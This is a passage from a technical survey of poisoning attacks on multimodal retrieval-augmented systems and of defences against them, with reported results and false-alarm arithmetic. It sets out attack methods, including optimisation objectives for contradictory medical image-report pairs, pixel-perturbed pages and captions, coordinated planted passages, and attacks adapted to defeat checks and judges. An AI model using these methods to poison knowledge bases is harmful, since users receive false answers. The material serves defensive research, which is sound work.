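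To test a stored caption, the defender would have to generate a new image from it. Honest records can fail this test because the image generator has to fill in everything the caption leaves out. For example, a caption about a ten-year guarantee could produce almost any image.

The check also favours some attackers. In the black-box attack of Ha and colleagues, the poisoned image was generated from the false caption with Stable Diffusion, and MirrorCheck also uses versions of Stable Diffusion. A second image generated from that caption would probably resemble the poisoned image more closely than an image generated from a genuine photograph's caption would resemble the photograph. The check could then rate the poisoned records among the most consistent in the knowledge base.

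The threshold would also need to change. Fares and colleagues choose the one that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate, without accounting for how rare poisoned records are.

The full pipeline takes about 15 seconds per image on one RTX A6000 graphics card: 0.2 seconds to write the caption, 5 to draw the picture and 10 to compare the two. At that speed, one card would need about 84 days to check all of InfoSeek once, while captioning alone would take about 27 hours. Cutting the drawing process from 50 steps to 10 reduces the time to 1.2 seconds per image, or under a week for InfoSeek, with a small loss in detection. A defender can also split the work across many cards.

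### Contradictory medical records

The clearest case for comparing content comes from medicine. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, present MedThreatRAG, a set of attacks on systems that retrieve X-rays together with their reports. One of these, cross-modal conflict injection, plants pairs in which the report contradicts the image. The attacker adjusts both to maximise

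λ₁ cos(i, c) + λ₂ log P(wrong answer | question, image, report)

where i and c are the embeddings of the image and the report, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. The second term makes the wrong answer more likely. The first raises the very similarity that an embedding check measures, so the pair can contradict itself and still pass. A content check compares the findings instead, and "consolidation in the right lower lobe" contradicts "the lungs appear clear" however close the embeddings are.

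Zuo and colleagues tested their attacks on two collections of chest X-rays at a poisoning rate of 35%. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5. Their description suggests that the variant they label "mixed" is the conflict injection, and the table presents it that way.

| Condition | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.00 | 88.37 |
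| Retrieval, no poisoning | 79.02 | 91.45 |
| Poisoned text | 53.73 | 86.28 |
| Poisoned images | 67.17 | 84.22 |
| Conflict injection ("mixed") | 51.36 | 74.93 |

Conflict injection did the most damage on both collections and made the system perform worse than it did with no retrieval. On IU-Xray, however, it was only about two points worse than poisoned text, so the false reports may account for most of the harm there. A poisoning rate of 35% is also far higher than most attackers could achieve in a large hospital archive.

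Zuo and colleagues recommend scoring each image-report pair for entailment and dropping pairs with a strong contradiction. They didn't test this filter, and it depends on a model that can read X-rays reliably. Without retrieval, LLaVA-Med-1.5 was about 75% accurate on IU-Xray. If a checker judged each claim independently with that accuracy, and all its mistakes were false contradictions, it would flag about 57% of unpoisoned reports that make three claims.

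Checking with a different model from the one under attack is also safer. The attacker has adjusted the image and the report to make that model answer wrongly. If the defender also uses it as the checker, it may accept the false report for the same reason that it gives the wrong answer.

### Page images without captions

Some knowledge bases have no captions to check. Visual document RAG stores each page of a PDF as a screenshot, which keeps charts and tables intact, and the retriever embeds the page image directly. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked such systems with a single planted page. They made small pixel changes to a page that was irrelevant to every query, which moved its embedding toward a target question and pushed the generator toward a chosen answer.

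When they had full access to the models and the retriever was CLIP, the page ranked first for its target question in all five runs. With the newer retrievers ColPali and GME, it ranked first in 40% to 80% of runs.

When a page like this enters the knowledge base, a defender can only compare its printed text with its embedding. They would extract the text with optical character recognition, embed it, and measure how close the two embeddings are. This should catch many pages with altered pixels, since the printed words stay the same while the page's embedding moves toward an unrelated question. Pages that are mostly charts would probably cause false alarms.

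The comparison would miss a page that openly prints the false statement, because the page's printed text and its embedding match. Shereen and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generate poisoned pages from a prompt, and attribute the partial success of these pages to the text in the images. Gemini's pages ranked first for a single target question in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the retriever, but the resulting answers only partly resembled the one the attacker wanted.

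Shereen and colleagues tested three other defences, all of which work at query time. Rewording the user's question made almost no difference, except that with ColPali the page ranked first in 20% of runs, down from 60%.

Retrieving five pages instead of one was a more useful defence with the GME retriever than with CLIP. With CLIP, the similarity between the system's answer and the attacker's target fell from 1.00 to about zero, but an attack optimised for five pages raised it to 0.57. With GME, the similarity fell from 0.56 to about zero and stayed there even under the adapted attack.

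The third defence used a vision-language model to judge whether the page was relevant to the question, whether the answer was relevant, and whether the page supported the answer. Two of the three judge models Shereen and colleagues tried gave the attacks average scores of 0.03 or less out of 1. When they optimised the page against the judge as well, the averages rose to between 0.79 and 1.00. They conclude that a judge doesn't make these systems robust.

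That is fair if the attacker knows which judge the system uses. But optimising the page against other judge models left these two judges' scores at 0.03 or below. So a defender who keeps the judge secret, or varies it at random as MirrorCheck does with its encoders, would still gain some protection.

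## Comparing a record with the query and with other retrieved records

Once a query arrives, the system can also compare each retrieved record with the question and with the other retrieved records. Neither comparison relies on the image contradicting its caption, so both might catch records that an image-caption check misses. But attackers write poisoned records for particular questions and can plant several that support one another.

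### Relevance to the question

A system can drop records that have a low similarity to the query. This removes irrelevant material but rarely a poisoned record, which had to outrank genuine ones to be retrieved. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha et al.) reports that its poisoned images were more similar to the query than the genuine images were, by 31.2% on MMQA and 40.7% on WebQA, two sets of questions about images and text. If a genuine image scored 0.25, a poisoned one with a score 31.2% higher would be at about 0.33, so any minimum score that removed the poisoned image would also remove the genuine one.

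An upper limit on a record's similarity to the query would catch some attacks. It might catch the clean-label attack from *Poisoned-MRAG* by Liu and colleagues, which changes an image's pixels to steer retrieval but keeps a caption that matches the image. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the attack in *DSPrompt*, the average similarity between poisoned records and their target queries rose from 0.78 to 0.97. In one example the genuine records scored about 0.80, so a limit of 0.90 would probably separate the two groups. But an attacker could stop at 0.85, which would keep the poisoned record under the limit and still rank it first.

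Other attacks leave no such gap. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an attack that changes the answer to a target query with a single planted record, and a second version that covers a whole class of queries. In the *DSPrompt* tests, the class version moved each poisoned record toward the centre of 60 images from the target class. Poisoned records then had an average similarity to the query of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for clean ones. The attack targets the middle of a class rather than a single question, which is probably why its records don't stand out.

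Ranking removes some crude mismatches. When Ha and colleagues put false captions on blank, noisy or unrelated images, image-only ranking left those records out, so a query-time check would not have examined them.

The system still retrieved the false captions when they were paired with the original images, but its answers hardly changed. The generator may have relied more on the image than on the text. If so, the same records could do more harm in a system that passes only captions to the generator, since it would have no image to weigh against the false statement.

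Checking the caption against the question may not help detect poisoning after image-only ranking, even though that ranking ignored the caption. *MM-PoisonRAG* tested a reranker with and without the caption. On MMQA, with LLaVA as the model, showing the caption raised the share of poisoned records retrieved from 43.2% to 55.2% for the black-box attack, and from 60.8% to 74.4% for the attack with access to the retriever. With one poisoned record for each of 125 questions, those increases equal 15 and 17 more poisoned records.

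The reranker was probably following its prompt. A caption that an attacker wrote to answer the question is highly relevant to it, while a genuine caption may only name what the picture shows. Asking the model whether the image supports the caption would test something different, but in the black-box attack the image was made from the caption, so it would most likely pass.

### Finding a better caption for the image

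An ordinary image-caption check compares an image only with its own caption, but other records can supply a second caption to try on the same image. The idea comes from RoCLIP, a method for training CLIP models on web data (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*).

Ordinary CLIP training pulls each image's embedding toward that of its own caption. Every few passes through the data, RoCLIP instead pulls it toward the best-fitting caption in a large and changing pool of other captions. A clean picture of a deer will usually be matched with another caption about deer. If an attacker has paired a deer picture with captions about trucks, it will also tend to be matched with a deer caption, or a random one, so the model is trained less often to link it with trucks. The method relies on the early part of training,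 when the embeddings of poisoned images and captions approach each other more slowly than those of clean pairs, so the poisoned caption is unlikely to be the best fit.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, RoCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on particular images from 93.75% to 12.5%. It cut the success rate of backdoor attacks, in which a small patch on any image triggers the wrong label, to 0%. When poisoned pairs made up as much as 1% of the data, RoCLIP could hold the success rate at 12.5% by swapping captions more often, but this somewhat reduced performance on other tasks. An attack counted as successful if the trained model misclassified an image, so these rates don't measure how often a RAG system would give a false answer.

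In *DSPrompt*, Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to retrieval as a baseline for their own defence. The system leaves the retriever unchanged. After a search, it finds the best-fitting caption in the knowledge base for each retrieved image and uses the result to rerank the candidates. A poisoned record loses its text if that text fits the image badly.

Re-matching makes better use of CLIP than a fixed threshold does. In Lee's experiment, CLIP was much better at choosing between a true and a false colour for the same picture than a threshold would be at catching the false one alone. Re-matching lets CLIP make that comparison, provided that the knowledge base holds a true caption for the picture. If a shop has a second record captioned "Alder desk chair in green", re-matching might correct the false "red" in the first. If the shop has only one record for the Alder, the best alternative caption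 may describe someone else's green chair, with the wrong price and dimensions. Re-matching would also easily displace the caption about the ten-year guarantee, since almost any mention of a green chair fits the photograph better.

The table gives the results from *DSPrompt*. A "clean answer" matches the answer the same system gives when the knowledge base contains no poisoned records. The soft prompts are the defence Liu and colleagues propose.

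| Attack and data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RoCLIP | Attack success, soft prompts | Clean answers, RoCLIP | Clean answers, soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye class attack, Places365 | 81.15% | 26.03% | 6.66% | 70.96% | 93.18% |
| PoisonedEye class attack, ImageNet | 62.67% | 32.30% | 4.40% | 60.10% | 95.40% |
| Globalized attack (GPA), WebQA | 87.00% | 38.00% | 0.64% | 17.00% | 80.21% |
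| Clean-label attack, InfoSeek | 60.00% | 58.00% | 12.00% | 56.00% | 70.00% |

RoCLIP did best on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. On WebQA it more than halved attack success, but most answers still differed from those a clean knowledge base gives, even if they weren't the ones the attacker wanted. Only 17% matched, hardly more than the 14.74% without a defence, and 83% of queries still had a poisoned record among the top three.

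RoCLIP had almost no effect on the clean-label attack. The fall from 60% to 58% amounts to one of the 50 target questions, and every question still had at least one poisoned record in its top three. RoCLIP probably did little because the image and caption still match, so re-matching has little to correct. The number of poisoned records may also matter. The attacker planted five for each question, so the best alternative caption for one poisoned image could easily have come from another poisoned record.

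The clean-answer figures for this attack need some caution because the text-matching rule is evidently loose. With RoCLIP, 58% of the 50 answers counted as successes for the attacker and 56% as matches with the clean answer, so at least seven must have counted as both.

An attacker who expects re-matching can also prepare for it. Let q be the query embedding, d the poisoned record's fused embedding, and i and c the embeddings of its image and caption. The adapted version of PoisonedEye changes the image's pixels to minimise

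(1 − β) ‖q − d‖² + β ‖i − c‖²

The first term keeps the record close to the query, and the second brings the image close enough to its own caption that no other caption fits better. Liu and colleagues used this version with β = 0.4 for both PoisonedEye rows. They cite Zhang and colleagues as finding that RoCLIP lowers the adapted attack's success rate by only 38.11%. In their own test on Places365, the reduction was larger, at 55 percentage points, or 68% of the original rate. The effect of re-matching seems to depend a good deal on the defender's implementation and the data.

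RoCLIP also increased query time on Places365 from 3.6 to 11.1 seconds, a factor of 3.08. The number of generator calls stayed the same, so the extra time comes from the re-matching. Comparing stored embeddings normally takes very little time, so a system that kept its image and caption embeddings separately could probably run the check much faster.

### A rival that retrains the retriever

All these figures for RoCLIP come from the paper that introduced DSPrompt, a competing defence. RoCLIP is a training method, so it had to be adapted to a task it wasn't designed for. DSPrompt adds soft prompts to the retriever rather than looking for disagreement. Soft prompts are small sets of vectors that training can adjust while the encoder's original parameters stay fixed. Each layer receives one, two or four of them, with more in the deeper layers, where the model aligns images with text. They increase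 the parameter count by less than 1%.

During training, a simulated attacker keeps creating new poisoned records against the current retriever, and training adjusts the soft prompts to rank those records below genuine ones. Another term in the training objective keeps the embeddings of genuine records close to their original positions. On Places365, this training lowered the average similarity between poisoned records and the query from 0.68 to 0.53, while the average for genuine records fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Each query took 1.85 times as long with the defence as without it.

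The results are strong, even though PoisonedEye was the only attack with a counterpart in training. However, the comparison is uneven because Liu and colleagues tested RoCLIP with PoisonedEye records adapted to defeat it, but apparently didn't test the retrained retriever with records optimised against it. All the attacks in the table also depend on optimising pixels, and the method works by making the encoder less sensitive to such changes. It may do much less against a newly generated picture of a red Alder chair, which is relevant to the question without any hidden alteration.

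### Agreement among several records

A system can also compare the content of several retrieved records on the same subject. IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, takes this approach. According to Liu and colleagues, it combines judgments about the images with explicit image-text matching, and separates hazardous references from the others in a set. They object that it depends on multiple redundant references for each query.

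That is a serious restriction for some knowledge bases. An encyclopedia may have dozens of photographs and descriptions of the White House, so many records would contradict a false one. The invented shop may have only one record for the Alder chair, and a hospital archive will usually have only one report on a particular X-ray.

Where redundancy exists, an attacker can add to it. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, studied this in text-only RAG. For each question, they had a language model choose a plausible wrong answer and write three passages supporting it in different words. The retriever then selected five passages for the generator. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1% of targeted queries. All three did for 52.9%, making up a majority of the retrieved passages even though three passages are a negligible share of a large knowledge base.

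Li and colleagues then tested two defences that rely on agreement. RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. ReliabilityRAG selects the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict. The two produced identical results. Among queries for which the system retrieved at least one planted passage, each defence lowered the attack success rate from 57.6% to 51.2%. Accuracy on clean retrievals fell by more, from 32.8% to 21.6%.

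Their performance depended on how many planted passages the system retrieved. Attack success was 22.8% with one planted passage, 51.9% with two, and 59.1% with three. Two passages out of five are not a majority, but they can be the largest group that agrees when the genuine passages are vague or answer the question differently.

The main test made retrieval somewhat easy for the attacker, because Li and colleagues inserted the planted passages into a list of 50 candidates rather than into the knowledge base. When they put the passages in the knowledge base, at least one reached the top five for 76.6% of queries, and all three did for 19.9%. The agreement defences did better in this setting, with an attack success rate of 41.7% compared with 51.3% for the undefended system, but that is still a modest gain for the accuracy lost.

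Li and colleagues propose treating close agreement as a possible warning. Their defence, CoordGuard, gives every pair of retrieved passages a score:

W = (similarity to each other) × (lower of their two similarities to the query)

For example, two passages with a similarity of 0.90 to each other and of 0.85 and 0.80 to the query get a score of 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. CoordGuard links pairs whose scores are unusually high for that query, then picks the linked group that scores highest on internal similarity, relevance and size. In the strictest mode, it always removes that group from the evidence.

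In the main test, this cut attack success to 16.7%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 32.8% to 19.2%. It intervened on about 90% of clean queries and removed roughly half of the five passages on average, because honest passages about the same event are also relevant to the query and similar to each other. In 80% of the clean cases where accuracy fell, the answer had come from a single source whose passages formed the deleted group. A more cautious version, which intervened only when the score was unusually high for a clean query, kept clean accuracy at 31.5% and reduced attack success to 33.1%.

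The strict mode lost much less clean accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It lost 1.6 points there and cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%. When attackers selected passages to lower their group score, attack success against it rose only from 18.0% to 21.9%. Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimised against the complete defended system.

How well this would work on image-text records is uncertain. A product catalogue may contain six photographs of one chair with nearly identical captions, and a filter that flags groups of similar records could remove all of them. An attacker can imitate that pattern by generating several views of the red Alder chair. Similarity alone doesn't show whether six people photographed a real chair or one person generated all the images, so the system would need to know who contributed each record.

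### Captions, images and text passages in QIMG-7

Agreement can mislead even when no attacker coordinates it. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces QIMG-7, a test set of 110 factual questions. The evidence comes in versions that combine clean or false text passages with clean or altered images. For each question, the system writes one answer without retrieved evidence, one from the text passages, and one from the text passages and an image. A judge model then scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well trusted evidence supports them.

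A simple consensus method chose whichever of the three answers was most similar to the other two. With false text passages, it averaged 0.481, slightly below the 0.490 for always using all the evidence. A likely reason is that two of the three answers came from the same false passages and probably resembled each other.

Eletter and colleagues also tested routers, which use prompts to decide whether to trust the evidence and which answer to return. The image attacks included caption flips, which keep the picture but give it a plausible false caption, and entity swaps, which replace the picture with one from another question. The table shows the scores when the text passages were also false. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answers and ran the routers.

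| Method | Caption flip | Entity swap |
|---|---|---|
| Always use all the evidence | 0.466 | 0.469 |
| Cascaded Router: filters untrustworthy evidence in two stages | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| Field-Selector: rates the text, then chooses an answer | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Conductor: chooses an answer or composes one | 0.719 | 0.731 |

The routers achieve these large apparent gains against mismatched images without receiving any pixels. Their input is the image's title, caption and page address, along with the text passages. In a caption flip, they can detect a conflict between the caption and a passage, but not one between the caption and the picture.

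Most of the improvement seems to come from rejecting the false text. When the text passages were false, Field-Selector returned the answer written without evidence 98.9% of the time. That answer averaged 0.765 across all the false-text conditions, higher than any router's score on either attack in the table. Ignoring retrieval works when the model can answer correctly without it, as it often could for these questions about well-known people and events, but it wouldn't help a customer asking about the Alder chair.

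Altered images did little damage on their own in this test set. With clean text, they changed the average score by at most 2.6 points out of 100, both for the system that used all the evidence and for the routers. False text with a clean image lowered it by 9.3 to 42.4 points. However, the questions rely mainly on text, so the results are weak evidence about systems that have only the image and its caption to rely on.

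How well the routers work also depends on the model that runs them. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Field-Selector made the answers worse when the text was false, scoring 0.255 compared with 0.376 for using all the evidence.

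## False alarms from noisy real-world captions

A check that compares an image with its caption treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. But people write captions for many reasons besides describing what is visible, so an honest caption can score as badly as a false one. In a large knowledge base, honest captions like these can account for nearly everything the check flags.

### Honest captions that don't describe the picture

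Some alt text has nothing to do with the image. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al.) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found no alt text on 22.1% of home page images. Of the images that had alt text, 10.9% had non-descriptive text such as "blank". *Concadia* (2021), a collection of 96,918 Wikipedia images with captions and descriptions, had to exclude images whose description was only a file name, a filler such as "alt text", or a pointer to the caption.

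Slogans are harder to filter out because they are well-formed phrases. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding et al., 2018) describes a dataset of 3.3 million image-caption pairs built from web alt text. One rejected caption, "The meaning of life", passed the grammar tests but contained no word for any object in its picture.

News captions usually do describe the picture, but they add facts that the image cannot show. In another example from Sharma and colleagues, the alt text places a worker clearing debris at the Taj Mahal Hotel in Balakot, Pakistan, on 7 November 2005. The worker and the debris can be confirmed from the photograph, but not the place or date. A large majority of otherwise good alt text also contains proper names, according to Sharma and Soricut's (2018) blog post about the dataset, *Conceptual Captions*.

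A claim-level check can label names and dates "not visible" and skip them. Captions that give context are harder to handle because they can seem to contradict the picture. Suppose the local news archive reprints its photograph of the flooded bridge a month later with the caption "The bridge at Marlow Cross, which reopened on Friday." The caption is true, but a model checking it against the picture will see an impassable bridge under water.

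With charts and diagrams, the caption often states a conclusion, such as a rise in chair sales, while the picture shows only bars and labels. Writing a new description may not help, because captioners also make more mistakes on such images. All the models tested in *HalDec-Bench* tended to write more incorrect sentences about illustrations and pictures of text than about other images. More recently, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, had one captioner describe several image collections and two judge models identify claims the images didn't support. The judges put the share of unsupported claims at 5.8% and 9.4% for anime drawings. For the collections of web images and photographs, one judge's figures ranged from 3.0% to 3.5% and the other's from 6.0% to 8.1%.

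Specialist images can fail the check because general encoders are trained mostly on ordinary web pictures. Such an encoder may never have learned to match "consolidation in the right lower lobe" to the grey pattern it describes. *Symbal* (2026), a method for finding errors that a captioner repeats across many images, tries two encoders trained on radiology data alongside a general one on chest X-rays.

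### How much noise researchers have measured

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with about 50 billion image-text pairs from web pages. They removed English pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26 on a multilingual version of CLIP. This filtering removed about 90% of the pairs.

A threshold borrowed from dataset filtering could therefore remove most of a knowledge base assembled from ordinary web pages. The 90% rejection rate doesn't mean that 90% of web captions are wrong, because nobody labelled the rejected pairs, and builders of a training set can discard good pairs when they have billions to spare. A shop or a hospital archive would also start with much better captions than the open web.

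Sharma and colleagues used a more lenient check. An image classifier assigned 5 to 20 labels to each picture, and a pair passed if at least one word of its alt text matched a label. This check still removed around 60% of the pairs that reached it, even though their filters for well-formed English had already discarded about 97% of the candidates. Current models would recognise more than these 2018 classifiers did.

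Human raters then judged a sample of about 4,000 finished pairs, with three raters per pair. At least one rater called the caption good in 96.9% of cases, at least two did in 90.3%, and all three did in 78.5%. The first and last figures imply failure rates of 3.1% and 21.5%, which are probably the origin of a widely repeated estimate that 3% to 20% of Conceptual Captions pairs are mismatched. If so, the two ends of the range depend on how many raters had to call the same captions good. *PCSR* (2025) and *ReCon* (2025) both still give that range, but *ReCon* describes the pairs as "mismatched or weakly-matched", which includes loose captions as well as wrong ones.

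The estimate leaves out the noise that matters most for a news archive, because Sharma and colleagues had replaced names with general terms and deleted dates and most places before the raters saw the captions. A caption about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville became "actors attend the premiere at festival".

For *MONET* (2026), a large open image-text dataset, people chose which of two captions better described each of 5,000 images. Long captions from Gemini and the open model InternVL3-8B won more often than the original captions. They also had higher cosine similarity with the images under three encoders, including SigLIP 2. The raters judged only how well each caption described the image, so an original caption could lose even if it contained the only useful fact about the picture.

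If a defender applies one threshold to a knowledge base that mixes human and generated captions, most of the records below it will probably have human-written captions. A false caption that a language model has fitted closely to the image will tend to score about as high as the other generated captions, so the threshold may miss it.

### Which people, languages and subjects fail most often

Hong and colleagues studied the failures in the small version of DataComp's web pool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They set the CLIP threshold to keep the top 30% overall, then compared the share of each group that passed.

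Language made a large difference to the pass rate. English accounted for 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 texts, and 48% of the English texts passed. If the sample as a whole passed at 30%, only about 20% of the rest did. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the next highest pass rates. This is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. However, a smaller gap between Western and non-Western websites sometimes remained when Hong and colleagues looked only at English.

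Failure rates also differed between groups of people. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" failed more often than captions with other identity terms. Among images in which Amazon's Rekognition software found a single face, it labelled 42.1% more as male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Older women did worse than older men, and younger men did worse than younger women. Rekognition makes mistakes and sorts everyone into two sexes, so these figures are approximate.

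Pass rates also varied by type of website. Stock photo sites had the highest, about 20 percentage points above the next category. Their captions help buyers find a picture, so they tend to list what is in it. Popular American and British news sites had much higher pass rates than news sites elsewhere.

Hong and colleagues note that this doesn't prove CLIP treats the groups differently. Some groups may appear more often on sites with poor alt text. Either way, a knowledge base will quarantine more records from honest contributors in those groups.

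A single false positive rate can hide differences between groups of captions. In the invented shop's catalogue, English captions have an average similarity score of 0.28 with their images, and a threshold of 0.20 flags about 5% of them. If the shop adds Portuguese listings that average 0.22 with the same spread, the same threshold flags about a third of them.

The encoder's training data can cause similar problems even when every caption is in English. *No Filter* (2024) compared models trained on English-only image-text pairs with models trained on pairs from around the world. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO, two standard benchmarks dominated by Western pictures. But they were worse at recognising objects in photographs of homes from many countries, and the gap was larger for poorer households. A defender who chose an encoder by its scores on these benchmarks could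 therefore pick the one that causes more false alarms on non-Western pictures.

### High scores from printed text

CLIP can recognize text in images to some extent, so a caption can score highly because its words appear in the image. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted by hand 500 image-caption pairs that had already passed LAION's filter.

| What connects the image to its caption | Share of pairs |
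|---|---|
| Visual content; no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Visual content; the image also has unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Visual content and matching printed text | 19.1% |
| Matching printed text only | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

In about a fifth of the sample, the score reflected only the words printed in the image. Many of these images were book covers. A seller could exploit this by printing "Alder desk chair in red" across a photograph of a green chair. The words might raise the similarity enough that a defender's check would miss the wrong colour.

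Maini and colleagues address the problem by masking any text inside the image before scoring it. A detector finds the areas that contain writing, a program fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and CLIP compares the result with the caption. The detector only locates text, which takes about a tenth of the computation of reading it.

They wanted to train models on visual features, so they were willing to discard images that consisted only of words. A knowledge base usually needs to keep such images. Book covers, posters, packaging and warning signs can be legitimate records that are useful mainly for their printed text, and many would fail the check once that text was masked. It is probably better to treat a large drop between the two scores as a reason to read the printed text and check it as a separate claim. In the seller's case, a vision-language model could then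 compare the printed word "red" with the chair's actual color.

Maini and colleagues attribute most of the unrelated pairs in the last row of the table to missing image links. LAION distributes web addresses rather than images, so the original image probably matched its caption before a placeholder replaced it. A knowledge base that stores links has the same weakness, and an attacker who controls the linked page can change the image after the check has run.

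### What false alarms do to a large knowledge base

Suppose a knowledge base holds 1,000,000 records, 50 of them poisoned, and a check detects 80% of poisoned records but also flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag 40 poisoned records and about 50,000 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

The table shows what happens at stricter settings.

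| False positive rate | Detection rate | Poisoned records caught | Honest records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 50,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.004% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 50% |

With a million honest records and only 50 poisoned ones, a check with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be wrong in more than 95% of its flags, even if it caught every poisoned record. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 40 honest records.

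The second row also overstates how many poisoned records the check catches, since a stricter threshold lets more of them through. If honest scores follow the invented shop's distribution and poisoned scores have the same spread, detecting 80% of poisoned records at a 5% false positive rate requires their scores to average about 0.156. Yang and colleagues' sheep-and-aeroplane pairs scored roughly that, so the 80% figure already assumes a careless attacker. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% moves the threshold from about 0.20 to 0.125 and cuts detection to about 27%, so the check catches 14 poisoned records instead of 40. To keep detection at 80%, the poisoned scores would have to average about 0.08.

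Tests on text-only RAG also suggest that strict settings can leave little protection. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) set several detectors to a nominal false positive rate of 1% and attacked a system that used Mistral-7B. Two of the detectors helped somewhat when the attacker planted one passage per question. With five planted passages, the system returned the attacker's answer for 98% to 100% of questions, and no detector stopped more than one of those answers on either dataset.

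The same error rates affect users directly at query time. If the system retrieves five honest records and the check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly dropping each one, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 0.5%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how many records hold the answer. Losing one record of five often does no harm, because another may contain the same fact. Ha and colleagues note that each question in MMQA has a single supporting image and caption, so a false positive rate of 5% would remove the needed evidence for about 5% of questions. WebQA questions often need two such pairs, and at the same rate the chance of losing at least one is almost 10%.

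The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because records retrieved for one question often share a source, a language and a caption style. In the extreme case where all five pass or fail together, only 5% of queries are affected, but those queries lose all five records. This could happen every time someone asks about a product that has only Portuguese listings.

### Ways to reduce false alarms

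Separate thresholds for each language, source or type of image reduce false alarms but weaken detection. In the shop's case, a threshold of about 0.14 for Portuguese would bring the false positive rate there down to 5%. But an unrelated photo and caption that score 0.15 would fail in English and pass in Portuguese, so an attacker has a reason to write in the language with the lowest threshold. Small groups also provide little data for calibration. With 1,000 trusted records, a threshold set to flag 0.1% of them depends on a single low score.

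A better encoder for the group, if one exists, avoids that trade-off. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) includes a study of pictures of regional things, such as codfish in Portugal and the ushanka, a fur hat, in Russia. Captions that used the specific word scored higher than generic ones under a multilingual CLIP model. That is encouraging, but a handful of examples is too few to estimate how many false alarms such an encoder would prevent.

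Lowering a suspicious record's rank, or down-weighting, is gentler than deleting it, because a genuine record flagged by mistake can still reach the generator if nothing better is available. The difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. On MMQA, Ha and colleagues report poisoned images that were 31.2% more similar to the query than the genuine ones. A 10% penalty would leave such an image in first place. A penalty of about 24% would bring it level with the genuine image, but a genuine record that loses 24% of its score will often drop out of the results too. Down-weighting will probably help most where poisoned and genuine records rank close together. Close rankings may be more common with the black-box attack, where CLIP alone, picking one record per MMQA question, returned the genuine one for 53.6% of questions and the poisoned one for 36.0%.

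Human review is realistic only after other measures have reduced the number of flagged records. At 30 seconds per record, 50,000 flags take about 417 hours and 1,000 take about eight. Reviewers also disagree about loose captions. In the Conceptual Captions ratings, the three raters disagreed on at least 18% of pairs. Reviewers need access to the record's source as well as the picture to check names and dates.

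Checking only retrieved records reduces the workload without changing the threshold. Suppose that in a month, the system retrieves 20,000 different records, including all 50 poisoned ones. At the original rates of 80% and 5%, the check catches 40 poisoned records and flags about 1,000 honest ones. Its precision is 3.8%, the same as when the false positive rate is cut to 0.1% across the whole knowledge base, but with no loss of detection. It is fairly reasonable to assume that every poisoned record is retrieved, since attackers design them for retrieval. However, unless the system withholds flagged records until someone has reviewed them, the first users to ask the question may get the false answer.

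### Replacing stored captions with generated ones

The most thorough way to remove noisy captions is to have a model write new ones from the images, which also takes little compute. Oh et al. generated captions for about 490 million images in roughly 12,700 GPU-hours on H200s. At that rate, one GPU could caption a million images in about 26 hours.

The new captions also contain errors. Oh and colleagues compared four sets of generated captions for the same 4,494 web images, looking at the first 64 words of each caption. They used two judge models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, to identify claims that the image did not support. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the shares judged unsupported.

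| Captions | Claims per caption | Unsupported (Qwen, Gemma) | Unsupported claims per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tag-like captions from Qwen3-VL | 6.4 | 1.4%, 2.8% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Oh and colleagues' own captions | 15.2 | 3.0%, 6.6% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10.8 | 6.9%, 9.7% | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| PixelProse | 12.6 | 12.9%, 16.1% | 1.6 to 2.0 |

The judges are also imperfect, and agreed with people on about 85% of a small sample of 43 claims. In 111 judgments of claims from Oh and colleagues' own captions, people never explicitly rejected a claim. Still, the table suggests that a defender who wants few errors should ask for short captions.

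These figures miss a larger problem because the audit doesn't check for people's names, dates or prices. It covers eight kinds of claim, such as objects, counts, lighting and printed text, and a generated caption could do perfectly on all eight and still omit everything a customer or a journalist wanted to know. The rewritten film premiere caption is accurate, but a system that stored only that version couldn't answer a question about who attended.

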